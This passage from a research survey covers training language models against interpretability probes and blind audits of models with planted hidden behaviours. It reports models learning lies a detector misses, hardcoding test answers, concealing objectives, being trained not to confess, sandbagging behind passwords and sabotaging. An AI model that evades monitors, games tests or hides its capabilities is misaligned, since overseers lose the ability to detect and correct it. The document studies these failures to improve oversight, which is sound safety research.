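*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes an early version of the first design. It addresses classifiers that do well in training for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. One of its examples is a model of hospital readmission among pneumonia patients. The model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma because the asthma patients in its data had received better care.

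Their method uses input gradients. An input gradient measures how much a network's output would change if one part of the input, such as a single pixel, changed slightly. People mark the parts of each training input that should not matter, and training penalises large gradients there:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

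Here ŷ is the probability the network gives class k for input n, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A is 1 where people have marked part d of the input as irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere. In most experiments λ₁ was 1,000. If the inner sum changes at a rate of 0.02 as a marked pixel gets brighter, that pixel adds 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss.

One test used handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner of each image. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images, but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level that this kind of network reached on digits without squares.

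Another test is closer to the maze with red doors, because two rules fitted the data equally well. In one class of small coloured images, the four corners had the same colour and three pixels in the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks learned the corner rule every time, but when training penalised reliance on the corners, they learned the top-row rule from the same images. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every training batch included some of them.

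When people don't know which reason is wrong, they can train a network, find the parts of the inputs where its gradients are largest, and train another network with a penalty on large gradients there. Repeating this produces a series of networks that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert chooses among them. On the coloured images, the first two networks learned the two rules, and the third did no better than guessing because no other rule worked.

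The penalty does not quite meet the strict definition of internals-based selection, because input gradients depend only on the function a network computes. Two networks that give the same output for every possible image receive the same penalty. But networks that agree only on the training images can have different gradients on those images, so the penalty measures how a network would respond to slightly altered images without anyone having to produce them. The penalty also requires people to mark the unwanted feature by its position in the input, which would be difficult for the maze agent because the same pixels show both a door's shape and its colour.

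Later research questioned why such penalties help. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, described in Quintin's roundup of alignment papers, examined networks that answer questions about pictures. Earlier researchers had improved these networks by training them to attend to the regions that people looked at. Training them to attend to random regions brought similar improvements, so the gains probably came from a general smoothing effect rather than from better reasons for the networks' answers. A later paper, *VisFIS*, found that training on human annotations could help more than training on random ones, but only when the method for explaining the network's decisions reflected what the network used to make them.

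Smoothing alone can't easily explain the result with coloured images, where the rule the network learned depended on where the penalty was applied. But the episode suggests a useful control, which is to penalise a random feature as well as the unwanted one and compare the results.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

A language model's unwanted features usually have no fixed position in the text, so researchers look for them in the activations. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) language models on answers containing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

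Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in July 2025. Researchers first find directions in the model's activations, for example with a sparse autoencoder. They then look at the texts on which each direction is strong and judge which directions represent something the model should not learn from the new data. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions each time the model processes a text. If the unwanted directions u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, an activation h becomes

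$$h' = h - \sum_i (u_i \cdot h)\,u_i$$

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0). After that direction is removed, the rest of the network receives (0, 4), and it would receive the same if the first number were 30. Strengthening the unwanted direction does not affect the output, so gradient descent does not push the weights toward it. After fine-tuning, the researchers stop removing the directions and run the model normally.

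The method requires a correct judgement about which directions to remove, but no examples of the behaviour people fear. Its reliance on that judgement makes it vulnerable to the problems with autoencoders. If an autoencoder has merged "red" and "door" into one direction, removing that direction would deprive the maze agent of information about doors as well as redness.

Training may also find another way to represent the concept. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* discusses a model that learns mathematics from texts written in the style of a pirate. The developers want it to learn only the mathematics, so they delete the part of each gradient that points in the "pirate" direction. The essay reports that this fails because the texts still require pirate language, and the model learns another way to produce it. Concept ablation is more thorough because it removes everything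 along the chosen direction before later layers receive it. But the model still has a high loss on every pirate word it fails to predict, so in principle training puts the same pressure on it to represent the concept elsewhere. Goodfire lists concept ablation fine-tuning among the methods that inspired its own work.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering does the opposite. The method comes from a 2025 paper on persona vectors by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method independently and describe the steps. They ask a model the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. Another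 language model checks that the answers fit the instructions. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\text{evil}}(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\text{helpful}}(q_i)$$

During fine-tuning, they add this vector to the model's activations with a chosen strength α, so that h becomes h + αe. They stop adding it after training.

Adding an "evil" vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can keep the model from becoming evil. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model no longer needs to move in that direction to fit the data. With invented numbers, suppose a model fits a set of insecure code best when its activations lie 3 units along the evil direction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply those 3 units. If the researchers supply the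 3 units themselves, the weights can stay as they are, and the model returns to 0 when the steering stops. If the researchers supply 5 units, training pushes the weights to supply −2, and the finished model leans away from the trait.

This also suggests an advantage over concept ablation. In the pirate example, removing the pirate direction leaves the loss on pirate words high, whereas adding it lowers that loss from the start, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn pirate language in any form.

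Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned open models on four sets of bad examples, in code, law, medicine and security. Preventative steering was very effective at stopping the misalignment from spreading to other subjects, and the models' answers remained coherent. However, it also made the models worse at learning the narrow behaviour in the data, though that may be welcome when the data are bad.

In reinforcement learning, preventative steering could stop a model from learning its task at all. This may be because the model has to produce the right answers itself, whereas fine-tuning on examples supplies them. A model steered towards evil may rarely earn a reward, which leaves little good behaviour to reinforce.

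Simpler methods can compete with it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) achieves a similar effect by instructing the model to misbehave during training and leaving out the instruction afterwards. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, this worked well on a model with 32 billion parameters but less well on one with 7 billion. The best method overall was to mix ordinary examples of good behaviour into the training data. The researchers chose answers, excluding refusals, to which several deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probabilities than an aligned model did. This method uses only those probabilities, so in these tests the researchers got better results without looking at the activations.

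A penalty on drifting from the original model also prevented emergent misalignment, but it did badly on an arithmetic task that required the model to behave very differently. The penalty opposes every large change in behaviour, including changes that a new task requires, while a persona vector targets one trait.

### A lie detector that helps to label the data

In the other design, a detector's reading determines which outputs are rewarded during training. Cundy and Gleave studied this design at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, an executive asks an assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately. The assistant's instructions mention that the company's app recommended unsuitable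 content to children, and the deceptive answer denies any incident.

The researchers trained a simple probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 5% of the examples. The probe then helped label the remaining examples. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie the probe caught was worth −1, and a lie it missed was worth 2. The 2 points represent hurried human raters who prefer a pleasing lie if nothing alerts them to it. The best strategy was therefore to tell only lies the probe would miss.

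Three things determined whether the trained models were honest. One was the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. Another was the training algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score best. The third was the strength β of a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from that of a reference model. With GRPO, the model maximises

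$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where R is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model.

| Training algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the rate of deception rose abruptly as the detector got worse. Once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, the trained models deceived users in more than 85% of their answers. With DPO, the rate rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, models trained with a weak penalty lied undetected about 90% of the time, while a strong penalty brought the rate of deception close to zero.

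The threshold of 70% is worrying because models trained against detectors at this level became deceptive even though indiscriminate lying would have earned less than honesty. If a detector catches a share t of lies, and a model lies without regard to the detector, its average reward per lie is 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. This is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever t is above one third, and it is −0.1 at t = 0.7. But GRPO could reinforce the particular lies that scored well, so a detector's average accuracy before training doesn't establish that honesty will earn more reward than lying.

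Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training algorithm with little exploration, a strong KL penalty, and a separate monitor not used in training. They could measure their detector's accuracy because they defined a lie as an answer that contradicts the instructions, but researchers have no confirmed cases of strategic deception on which to test a detector. It is also unclear whether developers of the most capable models could use a strong KL penalty, because recent methods for training reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties.

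### Cheating on programming tests

Cundy and Gleave rewarded successful lies directly, which makes their experiment a harsh but artificial test. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study, uses a more realistic setup in which a model earns rewards when its programs pass tests. The model can pass by writing the expected answers into a program without solving the problem. For example, a program that is supposed to add up a series could just return 12. This kind of cheating arises naturally in the study's programming tasks. A probe for deception lowers the reward, and a KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

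When both penalties were strong enough, training produced honest models. The abstract on the conference's website says that such settings "reliably yield" honest policies, while the version on FAR.AI's website says "can yield". A developer would need to know which wording is more accurate, because a method that usually works still requires another way to recognise the failures. Other runs produced models that were still dishonest but that the detector did not flag.

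The model's representations also drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the detector contributed to the reward. This suggests that ordinary training can make a detector less accurate even when nobody trains against it, contrary to what much of the debate about training on internals assumes. MacDermott's filter is affected too, because a probe fitted to an early version of a model may no longer work on the finished version, even if the developer keeps the probe out of training.

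Drift also changes what training rewards. As an invented example, suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, cheating always passes, and detected cheating loses 0.5 points. If the probe detects 80% of the cheating, a cheating program scores an average of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Honest work scores higher on average on any problem that the model can solve more than 60% of the time. If drift reduces the detection rate to 20%, cheating scores an average of 0.9, and honest work scores higher only on problems that the model solves more than 90% of the time. A KL penalty may help by slowing the drift and discouraging unusual answers.

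### Goodfire's rewards against hallucination

Goodfire has published a more favourable result. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, first labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers trained two probes on these labels, one to locate factual claims and one to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward. All the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model.

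The company reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations. Most of it depends on running the probes while the model answers questions:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| Inserting corrections into an answer makes the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions fix the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

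For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes about 90 by itself and 42 with the full system, which also generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose one. The original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims when the researchers gave it the same monitoring and inserted its corrections into the text. The full system's 58% reduction therefore combines the effects of training and monitoring, while the trained model by itself achieves a reduction of only about 10%.

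Prasad and colleagues checked for some obvious ways the improvement could be false. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. However, Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so errors in its judgement could affect both. The researchers audited some of the grades by hand to reduce this risk.

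The probes were also cheap. The researchers estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and would have cost about $344,000 using Gemini with web search. A company might therefore adopt the method to save money, whatever its views on safety.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe. They add that this could change with more training. Goodfire says elsewhere that the approach has kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

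### Updating the probe as the model changes

Goodfire's design avoids sending gradients through the probe, which many people expect to be the most dangerous way to use one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests exactly that. Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen used probes as the only signal for improving a model's behaviour, together with a KL penalty to preserve its other abilities. The loss is

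$$L = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here T is the set of tokens (roughly, words) in the model's answers, h is the activation at each token, and z is the score from one of K probes. A positive score indicates harm or dishonesty. A score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum. A score of −1 or lower adds nothing, so training stops lowering the score once it is well on the acceptable side.

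The experiments on harmful requests used two models that would comply: a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and an early Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. The experiments on honesty used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and measured whether its answers under pressure contradicted the beliefs it stated without pressure.

The main comparison was between frozen probes and probes that the researchers refitted to the current model after each training step. With frozen probes, harmful behaviour levelled off at a high rate. With updated probes, it fell substantially, and honesty improved in the other experiment. The models trained with updated probes also kept at least 95% of their general ability at the chosen stopping points. Using sixteen non-linear probes instead of a single linear one made little difference.

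The results with harmful requests also show that a probe-based penalty can discourage harmful answers without determining which harmless answers replace them. The trained models rarely refused and often treated a dangerous request as a harmless one. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions led to a recipe for chicken fajitas, which the model called a "bomb dish". This is safer than compliance, but a developer would probably prefer a clear refusal.

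The researchers also tested the models on harmful requests that they had not used to choose the stopping points, including deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. The models resisted these better than before. The evidence on honesty is weaker. The researchers chose the stopping point by its score on an honesty benchmark, so that score may be somewhat higher than it would be on new questions.

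### What the detector reads

These four experiments differ in whether the detector reads the model being trained or a frozen copy, and only some of them meet the strict definition of internals-based selection.

| Experiment | Network the detector reads | How the reading affects training | Can two networks that write the same text get different readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | The original model | Through labels on example answers | No |
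| Prasad and colleagues | A frozen copy of the original model | Through the reward | No |
| *The Obfuscation Atlas* | The model in training | Through the reward | Yes |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes* | The model in training | Through a gradient that passes through the probe | Yes |

Using an unchanging copy protects the detector from drift, but it gives up part of what the 2019 proposal was meant to achieve, such as distinguishing the agent that maximises button presses from the one that maximises light. A detector that reads the agents themselves could distinguish them, but training can make it obsolete.

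### When an acceptable solution is within reach

In both designs, training tends to give good results when the model can easily reach a solution that satisfies the penalty and still scores well. The coloured images show this most clearly. The top-row rule was as accurate as the corner rule, so penalising the corners was enough to make the network learn the top-row rule instead. When Ross and colleagues penalised both rules, the network had no accurate rule left that satisfied the penalty, and its accuracy fell to chance.

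Hallucinations are a fairly easy case too, because a model can always retract an uncertain claim. Retracting is so much easier than correcting that Prasad and colleagues had to add a constraint to keep the model making corrections. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, by contrast, an undetected lie always earned more reward than honesty. Only an accurate detector, a cautious algorithm or a strong KL penalty kept the models honest.

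In emergent misalignment, a model can fit the insecure code acceptably by learning one narrow habit, but ordinary training leads to general misalignment more easily. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights and is a more stable solution. Preventative steering helps by reducing the benefit of the general change, instead of penalising the model after it has changed.

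A developer can sometimes estimate in advance how easy the acceptable solution is. For programming tasks, the developer can measure how often the model solves each problem without cheating, and start with the problems it usually solves. Making this estimate is much harder for an unknown proxy objective, because the developer doesn't know what the model would have to give up. Quintin suggests a way to measure how hard a detector is to evade, which is the other half of the comparison. Researchers would penalise a network for using any of the features that could solve a task. If the detector then reports that the network uses none of them, but the network still solves the task, the detector must be missing something.

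### Fitting a new probe after training

Training on internals may not be worth doing, even for a large improvement in behaviour, if it ruins every later inspection. The researchers in Zurich and Tübingen therefore fitted new probes to their finished models. These separated harmful from harmless answers, and dishonest from honest ones, about as well as probes on the original models did. This is evidence against Neel Nanda's worry that repeated updates might push a network towards representations that no simple probe can read, at least for these two familiar concepts in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

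Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, which in this study were texts that the researchers supplied. A good result on such texts shows that a model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless writing. It is weaker evidence that the probe would detect the model's own remaining misbehaviour, which may be subtler than the examples. Cundy and Gleave found a partial signal in a model's own misbehaviour. Many of the lies from one of their deceptive models still scored higher on the old detector than truthful answers did, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

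The training algorithm may also affect what later probes can detect. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used probes to make a model's language less toxic. New probes still detected toxicity accurately after DPO training on pairs of answers ranked by the probe's scores, but not after supervised fine-tuning. The later success with updated probes suggests that passing gradients through a probe does not always prevent detection, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

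The toxicity experiment also included the same DPO training with a classifier in place of the probe. Probes on the resulting models did much worse. Developers who keep probes out of training may therefore still lose the ability to detect a property, so they would also need to test for this in models trained only on outputs.

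## Blind audits of models with planted problems

The researchers who fitted new probes after training knew which two concepts to look for, but a developer inspecting a new model doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Blind audits recreate this situation. One team trains a problem into a model, and a second team, which knows nothing about the training, tries to find it. The first team then reveals the problem, and the teams count the hits, misses and false alarms. These counts give the most direct estimates available of the pass rates that MacDermott's filter depends on.

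Researchers plant problems in models so that they know what an audit should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment arises on its own, the ground truth about a model is often unknown, and other differences between models are hard to control.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential blind auditing game. The researchers trained a model to please reward models, the learned scorers that stand in for human raters during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found it. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that their active directions helped teams identify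 the objective. This is encouraging because nobody had told the auditors what to look for. But one model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the game included no harmless models from which to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know what was planted, so later work has mostly used AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, which requires no access to a model's internals.

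### AuditBench

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour is to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is to write the expected answers into a program when a coding problem is impossible and present the result as a complete solution. Others, such as flattery, are obvious in ordinary conversation.

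Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models produced confessions when questioned, so the researchers trained them not to. Half the models were trained to imitate answers with the confessions removed. The other half were trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The KTO models produced fewer confessions than the others.

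The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the audited model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool, or 896 audits per tool.

Three of the tools change the form of the conversation. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes what a user might say. With text completion, the model continues text outside any chat. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes up to 100 prompts at a time and returns all the results.

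| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

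The other four white-box tools, which use a model's internals, also did worse than the top three. Of these four, activation oracles and a vector that steers models towards confessing did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

How much the five white-box tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents and then on imitation, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and then on imitation, they made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

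A developer who rejected models using the top three tools would be selecting on behaviour, because completions and invented user messages are outputs. The comparison was not quite even, however, because the agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to test. The oracles, autoencoders and logit lens always returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, and those prompts may not have activated the planted behaviour.

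### When a good tool doesn't help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

The agent sometimes neglected the tool it was given. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Steering models towards honesty sometimes distracted the agent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued these instead of asking its own questions. On the models that were easiest to audit, the agent did 11 percentage points worse with this steering than with chat alone.

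In other cases the agent had the evidence but couldn't draw the right conclusion. For the model that cheats on impossible coding problems, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. Someone who knew the answer would recognise the clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than thinking of one, so testing a tool on people who already know the answer overstates its value to an auditor who doesn't.

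A more successful case involved a model that argues against specific laws on AI. With chat alone, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 audits. Autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of governments prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

### Models that explain themselves

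A white-box tool may also get credit for something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, and chose in advance what each would reveal about it. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, given ten facts about the situation. Its rule might be to violate the policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts, and a third learned no explanation.

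An AI auditor received ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its decisions in new cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help the best possible auditor:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here D is the set of decisions the auditor has seen, V is the model's own explanation and W is the tool's output. Acc* is the best achievable accuracy at predicting the decision Y in a new case X. The quantity I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond everything else the auditor has. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, I is close to zero and no tool can add much.

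The experiments matched this. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a computation, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues think this is because gradients measure which facts change the decision, while the other tools mostly show which facts the model has processed. The same distinction matters for the maze agent, whose activations may represent both redness and doors while only one affects its route.

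### Auditing for deliberate underperformance

AuditBench cannot measure a false-alarm rate, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners did include harmless models in a game about sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. In the final round, two of the five models underperformed (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The red team, which built the models, could prove that these two were capable of more, because a password restored their full ability. The red team also gave some of the harmless models odd habits to mislead the auditors.

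In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes. In the second, they had up to 80 more hours and could train the models. They did not learn their first-phase results before starting the second phase.

| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
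| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They probably exaggerated some of their probabilities, because the scoring rules rewarded confidence. But in their report on the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", and Cedar was sandbagging on most of its tests.

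The deception probes had given high readings on Cedar across many tests, more consistently than on any other model. The auditors didn't trust these readings because they could not establish what the probes were responding to, and because the probes also reacted to harmless habits in other models. The probe on Maple, a harmless model, gave a false alarm that would have disappeared if the auditors had compared its readings with a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations. The tool-to-agent gap therefore affects people too, since the auditors discounted a correct warning from Cedar's internals.

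Training worked better. The auditors fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much their scores rose. A large rise suggests that the model already had the ability, because one example can't teach much. This exposed Cedar and would probably have exposed Oak, whose score on the relevant task rose by 35 percentage points when the researchers tried it after the game. But the auditors ran out of time before they could train any model on that task, or train Yew at all. The method also raised the scores of some harmless models, such as Baobab, which gained 10 points on a set of science questions.

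Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone can identify it. Similarly, in the theoretical work on backdoors, correcting a model's answers could be easier than finding out whether it had a backdoor.

The rules did not let the red team train models to defeat white-box tools. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, but they were not trained against readings of their activations. So neither study fully tests the worry from 2019 that a selector would have to be better at finding problems than a model is at hiding them.

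### How much a passed audit should change belief

We can apply Bayes' rule, as MacDermott does, to a model that passes an audit, using rates from the sandbagging game. In the second phase, the auditors missed one of two sandbagging models and flagged two of three harmless ones. Suppose 10% of models sandbag. Then 5% of all models would sandbag and pass, and 30% would be harmless and pass, so the chance that a passing model sandbags is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. A pass should slightly increase suspicion, because these auditors cleared harmless models less often than sandbagging ones.

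Fractions from so few models are unreliable. In the first phase, the auditors flagged every harmless model, so the calculation absurdly implies that any model that passes must be sandbagging. One remedy is to start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which changes the estimate from k/n to (k + 1)/(n + 2). The table uses this adjustment and adds a later audit from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). To test Anthropic's own audit methods, a person working with an automated agent examined three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones.

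| Audit | Problem models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance of a problem after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging game, phase one | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 22% |
| Sandbagging game, phase two | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 12% |
| Overt saboteurs | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3% |

The sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing, which probably explains much of the difference. Passing that audit is good evidence that a model is not openly sabotaging its work, but much weaker evidence that it is not hiding sabotage.

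Taylor and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to estimate detection rates, and the same is true of the sample of saboteurs. The 3% figure is based on five models and an assumed starting probability. If auditors caught all of 100 problem models and cleared all of 100 harmless ones, a pass would lower the probability of a problem from 10% to about 0.1%. Even that figure would apply only to models whose problems resembled the planted ones.

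### Whether planted problems are realistic

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrowly fine-tuned models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues note that planted problems can also be harder to find, because a team building a model to fool auditors may hide its problem better than ordinary training would. They add that a model that planned its sandbagging in a written chain of thought might be easier to catch.

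Zhong and colleagues reply that failures are informative even if the setting is artificial, because methods that struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed at harder real audits. This argument holds only if planted problems are easier to find than real ones.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They chose three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk into two small models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method rewrote part of one model's original training data. The other six added the quirk to a finished model, as most researchers do.

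Even among versions matched for behaviour, white-box tools did much better on some than on others. The realistic method usually produced some of the hardest models to read. The ranking of the other methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. People had recommended mixing unrelated text into the training data to make models more realistic. Doing so reduced the success of activation oracles in two comparisons, increased it in two and made little difference in four.

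The researchers then trained 96 more models to imitate the first set's answers, so these models learned the quirks from ordinary writing rather than from the special training texts. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the imitators, and 5.6% of the time in imitators of models trained by direct preference optimisation. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that some of the tools' earlier success came from the unnatural style of the training texts.

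The best results also generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was added, which a developer would not have for an objective that formed during the original training.

This suggests that many published detection rates are too high, but planting a problem can also make a model harder to interpret for reasons unrelated to the problem. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that this training often damages a model's other abilities. The 80 Pando models they measured had learned to output little more than "yes" or "no". These models' chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's.

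Wang and colleagues retrained these models by direct preference optimisation on the same rules, which restored much of what they had lost. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, it also did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Some of the logit lens's failures in *Pando* may therefore have occurred because the models were damaged, which weakens the reply that planted rules are a favourable test.

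To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues mix the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

A smaller q keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers look for a value that preserves enough of both.

### A test on problems nobody planted

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a method on planted problems first and then on natural ones. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small fraction p of the weights to change. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden context, it should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure this with

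$$R = \frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}$$

where e is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after fine-tuning, M_p is the model with a fraction p of its weights trainable, and M₁ is the model with all of them trainable. The choice of p matters, because with too few trainable weights no model learns the behaviour, and with too many they all do.

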